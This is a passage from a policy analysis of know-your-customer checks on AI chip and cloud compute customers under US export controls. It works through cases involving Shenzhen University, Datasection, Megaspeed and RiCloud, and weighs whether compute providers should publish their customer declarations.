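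Seal makes the opposite case for cloud providers in countries that are not under these controls. He writes that a well-run service depends on verification through serial-number audits, on-site inspections and the power to revoke access as soon as a customer breaks the rules. He considers this much better than sending chips to places where nobody can see or recover them. Seal is an executive who wants the US government to support American cloud companies and their partners abroad, and his opinion piece includes no audit results.

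Tang and Tran partly support him. Like Egan and Heim, they note that cloud providers already meter use and can in principle cut customers off. Members of their working group thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to chips exported to foreign data centers, such as keeping the chips in approved locations, screening users and allowing audits. A supplier can also refuse to sell more chips to an operator that won't admit an inspector.

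Most of this advantage comes from the data center's location rather than from renting out its chips. A company that receives H200s in Shanghai may itself be a cloud provider with detailed usage records and the power to cut off any customer, but an American auditor would still have trouble confirming those records. A data center in Norway that used all its chips itself would be easier to inspect than a cloud provider in Shanghai.

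Seal's qualifier "well-run" also matters. A provider can revoke access in seconds, but only after someone finds a reason to. Tang and Tran cite recent reports that users linked to China reached cloud services through intermediaries that hid their identities. Being able to cut those users off was of little use to the providers while they believed the customer was someone else.

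## Four cases in which the real customer came to light late

Most public revelations of who was really using a set of AI chips have come from journalists. In the four cases below, they identified the customer or owner from procurement notices, loan papers, company filings or people close to the deal. The same questions apply to each case: who used or received the chips, who knew, whether it was lawful at the time, how it became known, and what would have revealed it sooner.

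The legality of each case depends largely on whether the chips were moved to China, since shipping them there without a license was illegal but renting them abroad was apparently lawful for years.

### Shenzhen University and Amazon Web Services

In March 2024 a tender document showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The account gave the university access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China. The university bought the service through a Chinese company, Yunda Technology, for an unspecified project.

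Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld reported the purchase for Reuters later that year in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, after reviewing more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. They found that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries.

The university and Yunda knew about the arrangement. AWS presumably knew who held the account, but Baptista and colleagues did not establish whether it knew who the real customer was. AWS replied that it complies with all applicable US laws, while the university and Yunda did not respond. The rental was lawful on the usual reading of the rules. BIS's later 50 percent test would not change this, because a $28,000 rental covers far less than half of an AWS data center.

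At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used, the money would have bought 5,600 chip-hours, enough to run one eight-chip server for about 29 days. The university could have used 758 H100s, just over the November 2026 threshold, for only about seven hours. The new rule therefore probably would not have affected this purchase, and certainly not if the servers were in the United States.

Some of the other tenders were much larger. According to a companion list from Reuters, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so:

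4,000 × 4,992 = 19,968,000 TPP

That is well over the threshold. A company in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used, so the chips may already have been in China. Two months after the institute's filing, the Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List for acquiring US technology for quantum computing.

A tender document can also overstate what a buyer gets. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an AWS account that was supposed to give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS told Reuters that most of the contract was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. Outsiders can't check this reply, but an auditor with AWS's usage records could.

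AWS could have found Shenzhen University by requiring its resellers to identify their customers, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for foreign resellers. A public declaration by AWS would not have helped, because a $28,000 account is too small to change any percentage AWS might publish. Issues in Science and Technology notes that the purchase came to light only because reporters searched the customer's own paperwork.

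### Datasection and Tencent

Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to sell marketing services, became one of Asia's largest neoclouds mainly by serving one customer. Its announcements described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Around the end of 2025, the Financial Times and Barron's each reported, citing unnamed sources, that the customer was the Chinese technology group Tencent.

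ServerNews, a Russian technology site, summarizes the Financial Times report. In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract with the customer and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200s. The chips arrived in Japan the next month for a data center near Osaka. A second contract, worth $800 million, was for a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300s would cost $521 million. Sources said Datasection had reserved most of these 15,000 chips for Tencent for three years.

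The Osaka chips have an aggregate TPP of about 180 million, or 15 times the November 2026 threshold. The first 10,000 chips for Sydney would add 540 million.

Tencent reportedly dealt with Datasection through NowNaw, a Tokyo intermediary. Some Japanese banks apparently knew about Tencent. UDN's *騰訊遠端從日商取得Blackwell算力 技鋼和英業達是伺服器供應商*, a Taiwanese account of the Barron's report, cites a source who said that Datasection could not get financing from the major banks because Tencent might cause regulatory and reputational problems. Datasection instead raised the money by selling a Singaporean shareholder warrants, which are rights to buy its shares later at a set price. If this is right, lenders learned in 2025 who the real customer was, which chip suppliers have been expected to ask only since November 2026.

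*Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered Barron's with "I don't say yes; I don't say no." Nvidia replied that the export rules by design "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries by approved firms". That reply defends the arrangement but does not show whether Nvidia knew about Tencent. All the companies in the deal told the Financial Times that they complied with the law.

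#### Was it lawful?

A lawyer at Miller & Chevalier told Barron's that the rules did not restrict remote use unless the government considered the company a particular security risk. Representative Mike Lawler called this a dangerous loophole, which implies that he also thought remote use was legal.

BIS's 50 percent test leads to the opposite conclusion. Tencent was reportedly the only user in Osaka, and the customer signed its contract before the servers arrived. These facts strongly support BIS's interpretation. But Datasection said that Nvidia and the Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips. That approval would help Datasection a great deal only if it had told them about Tencent.

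The reported contracts let Datasection withdraw if the United States changes its rules on China. If Datasection still serves Tencent, it now needs a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. The Osaka site would also fail Nvidia's reported 51 percent condition.

#### The question that would have revealed it

A check on the direct customer's owners could have gone no further than NowNaw. Datasection's supplier needed to ask whom NowNaw was acting for and make the sale depend on the answer.

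A public declaration could have revealed the customer's country without its name. "One of the world's largest cloud providers" could also mean Microsoft or Amazon. The entry in Skarvik's model declaration for access "by or for" companies from restricted countries would have removed the ambiguity. A list of direct customers by headquarters, however, might have shown only Japan. But with a single dominant customer, naming China would have left few candidates besides Tencent and Alibaba.

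### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* names Alibaba and ByteDance as customers of its cloud service, which rents out access to chips. The criminal investigation concerns a separate suspicion that Megaspeed helped move chips into China.

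#### What a check in 2023 would have found

Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023. Singapore's company register, however, shows that the company dates from September 2015, when it was called 7Road International after its original parent, a Chinese gaming company. In March 2023 it changed its name and Huang Le Limited took it over. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, became a director that month and left the board in November, when a new company called Swiftdata took over all the shares.

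Megaspeed would have passed BIS's check for companies founded after October 2022. Its former name would have been a much better clue. Four days is long enough to get a register extract showing that name, but hardly long enough to find out who would pay for the chips and use them.

A supplier that checked only the directors listed in the register would also have missed Huang after her directorship ended in 2023. Yet Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller when its investigation began in February 2025. Singapore police later gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning because they assessed that she had provided inaccurate information to play down her role.

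In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China. The denial may have been technically defensible, since Swiftdata owned all of Megaspeed's shares by then, but it is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's origins as a 7Road subsidiary.

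#### Chips in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg traced restricted Nvidia hardware to a Shanghai data center, the Yangtze River Delta Project, through loan documents that two companies had filed. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a server rack as collateral for 96 million yuan and listed its serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. The model name matched a GB300 NVL72, which has never been legal to ship to China without a US license.

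The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, reported having a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s. In May 2025 it received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. A customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 each was far too high for a chassis and about right for a server with Hopper chips.

The site has several links to Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and calls the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai site and presented it as its largest data center, without naming the country. Megaspeed's original parent, 7Road, acquired 16.7 percent of Shanghai Kezhan through a subsidiary.

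None of this shows how the hardware got there. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Gigabyte would not tell Bloomberg who first bought the rack, citing company policy, and said it complied with applicable laws. Gigabyte's sales records would be the obvious place for an investigator to start.

Better customer checks might not have found these chips. A data center could describe all its tenants truthfully while some of its servers were in another country. Inspectors would have needed to match serial numbers against sales records or get a location signal from the rack. The Shanghai lenders did have a description of the hardware, because they wanted security for their loans.

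#### What Nvidia and the US government knew

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring flagged suspicious activity, according to the joint statement with the Justice Department described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

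Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, nevertheless told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When senators asked him about this on 3 December 2026, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He said he had known of government investigations since "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he learned of the no-sell listing, which Nvidia's general counsel had ordered.

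A company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution without concluding that the customer broke the law. But the public statement did not reveal that Nvidia had already stopped selling to the customer.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also announced a new chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he conceded at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Representative Brian Mast, who had questioned Nvidia's general counsel the day before, criticized the company in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), saying it probably had controls suited to "a video game chip making company".

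The government was also slow, taking seventeen months after its site visit to impose any public restriction on Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The delay may partly reflect a wider pause, since the department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia's private list gave no public warning to other companies that dealt with Megaspeed.

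#### Megaspeed's present legal status

BIS added Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. One of the five, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Suppliers now need a license to send US-regulated goods to any of the seven companies, and BIS will probably refuse to grant one. Shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

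The listing is based on a "significant risk" of diversion, as quoted in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, not on a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. US prosecutors had announced no charges against the company when the two departments published their joint statement in mid-November. Singapore police are still investigating Megaspeed and six individuals over possible false declarations about server purchases, though they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense relating to the declarations.

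Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had listed Megaspeed without "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's chips, since a Taiwanese company makes most of them. BIS rejected this, saying that nobody could now lawfully export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever they were made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. The omission could still matter for less powerful chips.

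Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance. An inventory would be useful, especially if the firm compares it with suppliers' serial numbers and gives the results to BIS.

### RiCloud AI and Aivres

The last case is about Chinese ownership of two companies in California. According to Yeni Şafak's *Chinese-owned firms in US buy Nvidia’s most advanced AI chips*, CBS News reported on it in November 2026, using research by the Washington nonprofit C4ADS into corporate filings and ownership records.

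RiCloud AI is a data center company in San Jose. CBS identified its parent as Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was founded, and later a "preferred" partner with early access to chips. CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college, but this does little to show who uses the chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

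Aivres changed its name from Inspur Systems after the United States put Inspur companies on the Entity List in March 2023. Court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of China's Inspur group. It remains an "elite" Nvidia partner, the highest tier. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List, and it did not respond to CBS, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Is Nvidia selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in California?*.

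#### Why a California address matters

Nvidia generally needed no export license to supply either company inside the United States, but it could not lawfully sell them chips it knew someone would export illegally. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* calls the companies "fronts", which goes beyond the evidence, because a Chinese company may openly own an American subsidiary and Yuxing is publicly listed.

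If RiCloud sent its chips abroad, for example to its own data center in Norway, it would need a license despite its address, because its parent is in Shenzhen. Aivres mostly sold to other companies. It exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, according to a New York Times analysis cited by CBS. Those computers went to Megaspeed and another Malaysian provider, Aolani. IBTimes UK cautions that the trade records do not show any illegal transfer to China.

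The Entity List did not stop these sales. BIS added six more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025. One of them had earlier moved its registered address to about two kilometers from its parent's, possibly to get around the first listing, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres either, because it is an American company.

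#### A whisky importer and 300 servers

This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 Nvidia B300 servers, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. If each server has eight chips, the lease covers:

2,400 × 54,000 = 129,600,000 TPP

That is nearly 11 times the November threshold. Agencia reported net income of $609,000 for 2025, according to Attack of the Fanboy, so the lease is worth almost 200 times that. Agencia did not respond to CBS.

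The order is so far from Agencia's usual business that it calls for an explanation, although these figures are not evidence that Agencia has Chinese customers. The company has announced a move into AI and could finance it with borrowed money or new shares. RiCloud should ask where the servers will be located, who has agreed to rent them and who is financing the lease. If the servers are going abroad, the answers matter to RiCloud's own position as a supplier because of section 744.24.

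#### How published sales figures classify the two firms

In November 2025 Nvidia began sorting its published regional sales by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, which added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings of customers headquartered in China, according to IBTimes UK. The underlying sales were the same, so the billing addresses had obscured a large amount of business with these customers.

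Sorting sales by the customer's headquarters can also hide a foreign parent. According to Outlook India, Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as American because RiCloud is headquartered in San Jose. Sorting by the ultimate parent's headquarters would have put those sales under China. Even then, the figure would show only who bought the hardware. Nvidia warns that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all be in different places.

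### Which cases a KYC duty would have caught

| Question | Shenzhen University | Datasection | Megaspeed | RiCloud AI and Aivres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who used or received the chips? | The university, by renting | Reportedly Tencent, by renting | Reportedly Alibaba and ByteDance, by renting; Shanghai companies had restricted chips, but their route is unproven | The two firms, which leased or sold servers to others |
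| Who knew? | The university and its reseller; unclear whether AWS did | Datasection, its intermediary and apparently some banks | Megaspeed knew its tenants; the US government suspected diversion from 2024 | Anyone who read the ownership filings |
| Was it lawful at the time? | Yes, on the usual reading | Apparently, though BIS's later interpretation disputes it | Renting: same dispute as for Datasection. Diversion: illegal, but no charges announced | US sales generally yes; no proof of illegal exports |
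| How did it become known? | Reuters read public tenders | Unnamed sources told two newspapers | Government monitoring, then newspapers and loan filings | CBS and C4ADS read company and court records |
| What would have revealed it sooner? | Asking the reseller for its customers | Asking whom the intermediary acted for, or publishing access "by or for" Chinese companies | Renting: asking about customers. Diversion: tracing serial numbers | Asking for the ultimate parent |

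A KYC duty of the kind in the November 2026 rule would have been most likely to reveal the real customer in the Datasection case, because the customer was huge and the supplier could have withheld the chips until it was told who the customer was. The duty should also have revealed Megaspeed's Chinese tenants. It would have been much less likely to detect Shenzhen University, whose purchase was tiny, or the servers in Shanghai, which would not have appeared on even an honest list of tenants.

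The RiCloud and Aivres cases are a different kind of failure, if they are failures at all. Both companies' parents were on record, so Nvidia either knew who owned them or had not asked, and the rules allowed it to sell to them either way. Requiring a seller to identify a customer's parent changes little if the sale is legal whoever the parent is.

Outside investigators uncovered the real customers in the cases of Shenzhen University and the chips in Shanghai, using documents that someone had filed to buy a service or borrow money. For Datasection, the public still has only claims from unnamed sources, which a published breakdown of its customers by country could have confirmed or contradicted.

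These four cases can't show how often KYC works. Newspapers usually have nothing to report when a provider turns away a customer that won't name its parent, or when an intermediary successfully hides its client.

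## The case for and against publishing KYC declarations

Although published figures might have settled who Datasection's customers were, hardly anyone has asked compute providers to publish them.

### Who has asked for what

People who want better customer checks usually want providers to send the results to a government. Egan and Heim write of "greater public oversight of frontier AI development", but under their scheme providers would report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department and wouldn't have to publish anything. The article in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that providers verify their customers and "report that information to federal authorities". *Governing Through the Cloud* describes providers as record keepers that give policymakers a better view of AI development. In his DC Journal opinion piece, Marc Seal calls for standardized reports on inventory, logging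 and access controls but doesn't specify who should read them.

Members of Congress have mostly sought information for their own use. For her oversight work, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia in a June 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) whether its audit committee had reviewed its customer checks since prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with smuggling. She also asked whether outside auditors had evaluated Nvidia's export compliance.

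Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks had earlier asked the Commerce Department to disclose every application to sell H200 chips to Chinese companies, and each approval within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025). It is unclear from the article whether they wanted the information made public. According to another letter about the H200 decision, also from the Senate Banking Committee website, the public "deserves to know" whether corporate influence shaped the decision, but this concerns the government's reasons rather than a compute provider's customer checks.

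Shareholders have come closest to asking for KYC declarations to be published. Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network, keeps a database of their proposals. One, listed as *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, asked Microsoft to publish a report on how well its checks stop customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. It won 26.34 percent of the vote. Another, listed as *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*, criticized Amazon for not mentioning customer due diligence in its disclosures and won 16.79 percent.

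Two more shareholder requests never reached a vote. PRI's *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION* records that shareholders withdrew a request that cited KYC by name and sought an independent report on Nvidia's customers. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists the other request as omitted; it asked Amazon to publicly explain any AI and cloud sales that conflicted with its own policy.

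| Who asked | What they wanted | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, in the November 2026 rule | A data center's KYC information | The chip supplier, which must be able to provide it |
| Egan and Heim | Reports on high-risk customers | The US government |
| Senator Warren, June 2026 | Answers about Nvidia's customer checks and audits | Warren |
| Microsoft shareholders | A report on how well customer checks work | The public |
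| Amazon shareholders, in the omitted proposal | A report on sales that conflict with company policy | The public |

All four shareholder proposals are about human rights rather than export controls, though the two subjects overlap. The Nvidia proposal, for example, cited chips sold to a cloud center in Xinjiang that the Chinese government used for surveillance. None of the four proposals asked for customers' shares of compute by country. Shareholder pressure may also be weakening, since Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* found fewer proposals on social issues at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2026 than in 2024.

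### Testing a public statement against other records

Publication would give outsiders a specific claim to test, and Warren's letter shows how much the wording of such a claim matters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that its chip market share in China had "dropped to zero". Two weeks later Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits if a share price falls), alleged that China still accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, through smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

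Huang and Culper could both be right, because Huang was talking about sales in China, while Culper also counted chips sold elsewhere that it believed served Chinese demand. A declaration that classified customers by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, and included work done for Chinese companies, would leave less room for this kind of disagreement.

Outsiders can challenge even a vague statement, as they did with Microsoft's. In 2025 the company announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The shareholders behind the Microsoft proposal objected that the company had not named the firm, described the assessments or defined "harm". That August, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.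 Microsoft reviewed the matter again, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and cut off the unit's access to some services in September.

The public statement made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the new report, but the decisive information came from leaked documents and insiders. Publishing a declaration seems most useful when someone else already has a record that could contradict the provider. For compute, that record might be a Chinese university's tender, a loan filing or a former employee's account.

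A provider should be careful about claiming to have no Chinese customers, because even a purchase as small as Shenzhen University's would disprove that claim, though it would not contradict a published percentage.

### Comparing one provider with another

Suppliers, lenders and host governments could also use declarations to compare providers. A chip supplier gains least from this, because it can ask for more detail in private and refuse to sell until it gets an answer. A large lender can likewise refuse to lend. Publication would help those with less leverage, such as a local bank financing one server hall, or a company that is choosing a provider and worries that it might lose access to new chips.

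They can make this comparison only if providers define terms such as "Chinese customer" in the same way. Seal's call for standardized reporting is therefore sensible, whoever receives the reports.

A closed registry could provide much of the benefit without publication. Banks already use the KYC Registry, run by the bank messaging network Swift. A bank uploads its documents once and decides which other banks may see them. A similar registry for neoclouds would save them from answering each supplier separately. However, journalists, rival companies and former employees couldn't see the declarations, so they couldn't use the registry to catch a false claim.

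### Liability for false statements

A company that lies in a public declaration may face lawsuits or penalties. If its shares or bonds trade publicly, investors and securities regulators can act against misleading statements about matters important to its value, which for a neocloud clearly include access to chips.

Danske Bank is a useful precedent because it misled both the public and its business partners. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to a fraud conspiracy for misleading American banks about its Estonian branch's customers and anti-money-laundering controls, and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It also agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission about $413 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the same controls.

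These penalties came years after the problem began. An employee had warned Danske's management about the Estonian branch in 2013. The case also shows that even private answers can carry liability. Publishing a statement increases the number of people who might have relied on it and could complain.

Executives' informal remarks may have consequences too. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that Warren and Senator Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's comments had misled officials and influenced their decision to license chip exports to China.

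Liability also gives lawyers a reason to make a declaration as vague as the short Skarvik statement quoted earlier, which would be almost impossible to prove false. If publication is voluntary and each provider chooses its own wording, the most careful provider may take on the most legal risk. A standard form would reduce this problem because a missing answer would be obvious.

### Judging whether an export was sound

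The Commerce Department generally keeps license information confidential, so the public can't judge whether officials were right to approve a chip sale. In December 2025, the public learned from unnamed sources cited by Reuters that Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China would probably total 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Even the lower figure amounts to about 633 million TPP, or 53 times the November 2026 threshold for remote access.

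A provider's declaration would fill little of this gap. It could show that a data center's restricted-country customers were below the threshold, but not what BIS knew when it approved a shipment or what conditions it imposed. An unaudited KYC declaration would also be an assurance from a company with a financial stake in the result. In their March 2026 letter, Warren and Banks argued that BIS "can no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives" with such a stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

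The Commerce Department could address the gap more directly by publishing its own totals, such as the number of licenses and the aggregate TPP it approved for each country. It would not have to name applicants, but in a country with only one large buyer, the total might reveal that buyer's order.

### Trade secrets and customers' security

Customers have good reasons not to want providers to publish their names or how many chips they rent. A rival could use that information to estimate the size of an AI project, and a hacker could use it to decide which data center to attack.

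Publishing only totals avoids most of this, and can reveal less than a confidential report. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed confidential reports that would include names, training dates and security details. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the US plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. A public declaration that Norwegian companies use 25–50 percent of a data center would contain none of the names, dates or security details in those reports.

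Publishing only totals does little to protect a customer's confidentiality when that customer accounts for most of the total, so statistical offices often withhold a figure if it comes mostly from a single company. If Datasection had followed that practice in 2025, it would have withheld the Chinese share of its compute, which was what outsiders wanted to know.

If the provider had reported only whether restricted-country companies exceeded the threshold, as suggested earlier for small providers, it would have hidden the number of chips, but the customer would still have been fairly easy to guess. In such a case, the provider should give the supplier the customer's name in confidence and may have to withhold it from the public.

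Declarations could also help customers evade the checks. If a provider publishes an ownership cut-off of 10 percent, an investor can hold 9 percent to avoid it, just as bank customers can keep transactions under the $10,000 reporting limit. Keeping the cut-off secret achieves little, since every applicant sees it on the form. Providers have a better case for keeping their internal criteria secret, such as how much growth triggers a review or which signs they use to link accounts. A provider could declare that it looks for sudden growth without stating how much.

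### Loss of business to rivals and to Chinese chips

Seal warns that if US companies avoid cloud business in Southeast Asia, Huawei will build the region's data centers, and Huawei's standards and software will become established there. Tang and Tran describe a similar risk from tighter checks. Customers concerned about foreign intelligence gathering may prefer computing power in their own country. Customers may also move to providers outside the United States if some providers have looser rules than others.

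Restricting cloud access could even increase smuggling. Tang and Tran point out that companies unable to rent chips may try to buy them, putting more pressure on hardware controls. Conversely, if China received many H200s, companies there might rent less, because owning chips can be cheaper and more predictable.

These drawbacks come mainly from checking or refusing customers. Publishing totals adds much less, because a Chinese company that objects to identifying its owners will do so before the provider publishes anything. Publication mostly hurts providers that lawfully serve some Chinese customers and admit it. Some sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly want neoclouds to have no Chinese customers, so a provider that honestly reports 5 percent Chinese customers might lose its next chip order, while a competitor with 20 percent could avoid that by not reporting.

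A seller that asks every neocloud the same question would remove that disadvantage. The honest provider might still attract more attention from politicians and journalists. Voluntary declarations will therefore probably come first from providers with few or no Chinese customers, and these early declarations would make the industry look less dependent on China than it is.

China's policy also limits how much business American companies could keep if KYC declarations went unpublished. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has made some imports of foreign chips conditional on buying Chinese ones. Beijing seems likely to promote Chinese chips regardless of what Norwegian or Malaysian data centers publish.

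### Whether customer checks amount to surveillance

Critics may object that KYC lets the government watch private cloud users. The article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that the government would learn who the customers were without seeing their private content. Egan and Heim designed their scheme on the same principle. They expected an industry backlash against requirements that significantly affected privacy, and cited the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as evidence of the tension.

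The reply is correct about content, but information about identity can be sensitive too. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes each beneficial owner's home address, date and place of birth, nationality and government identification number. They also suggest treating senior managers' affiliations with research institutions in a country of concern as a sign of high risk. A start-up could come to the government's attention because its chief scientist has a part-time post at a university in Beijing. That might justify a question, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

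Checks can also expand to smaller customers. Members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the government might have to set its monitoring threshold ten times lower. For a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, that would mean monitoring anyone with about 76 H100s, which many university groups and start-ups might rent. To link those customers' accounts, providers would need behavioral data, which reveals a lot about what a person or company is doing even though it isn't content either.

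Foreign customers have the further objection that they would be reporting to a government they didn't elect. Allison and Triolo connect European unease to the 2013 Snowden revelations about US surveillance and to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that made it easier for American courts to obtain data held abroad. They suggest that AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which could share selected information with one another. US cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its report.

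The surveillance objection applies much more to named reports sent to governments than to published totals. Publishing totals could help answer the objection. Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data in 2010, and other technology companies followed. US law lets them report many national security requests in broad numerical ranges. A KYC declaration could likewise state how many customers the provider had reported to governments in the past year. Readers could then see whether it was reporting three customers or 3,000, although they couldn't judge whether the reports were justified.

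### An experiment with anonymous shell companies

A declaration describes what a provider intends to do, or believes it does. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as suspicious customers to find out how firms actually treat them, and described the results in a 2012 report and a 2014 book, both called *Global Shell Games*.

A shell company has no significant business of its own. International standards require countries to make its real owners traceable, and firms that set up companies are supposed to check their clients' identities. Findley and his colleagues sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking to set up a company confidentially.

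The researchers posed as consultants and varied the emails they sent. Some came from apparently low-risk customers in small, rich countries. Others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, they could attribute differences in the average response to the wording.

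Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

Findley and his colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company:

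| Where the firms were | Average number of approaches |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
| Poorer, developing countries | 11.9 |
| Rich, developed countries | 7.8 |

Firms in tax havens did better than those in countries such as Britain and the United States, contrary to what many people would expect. A compute supplier that trusted a neocloud because it was based in a respectable country could be making the same mistake.

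The figures also bear on the worry that declarations would help customers find lenient providers. An average of 7.8 approaches means that roughly 13 percent of them succeeded. If each firm's answer was independent of the others, someone who wrote to 20 firms in rich countries had this chance of at least one offer:

1 − (1 − 1/7.8)^20 ≈ 94%

In tax havens the chance was about 56 percent. Customers could find a lenient firm in an afternoon even if no firm published its policies. Publishing them would save these customers some emails, but it would also show suppliers and regulators which firms had weak policies.

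#### How similar renting chips is

The experiment is evidence that written rules and actual checks can differ widely. It did not test public declarations, because it did not compare firms that published their policies with firms that did not.

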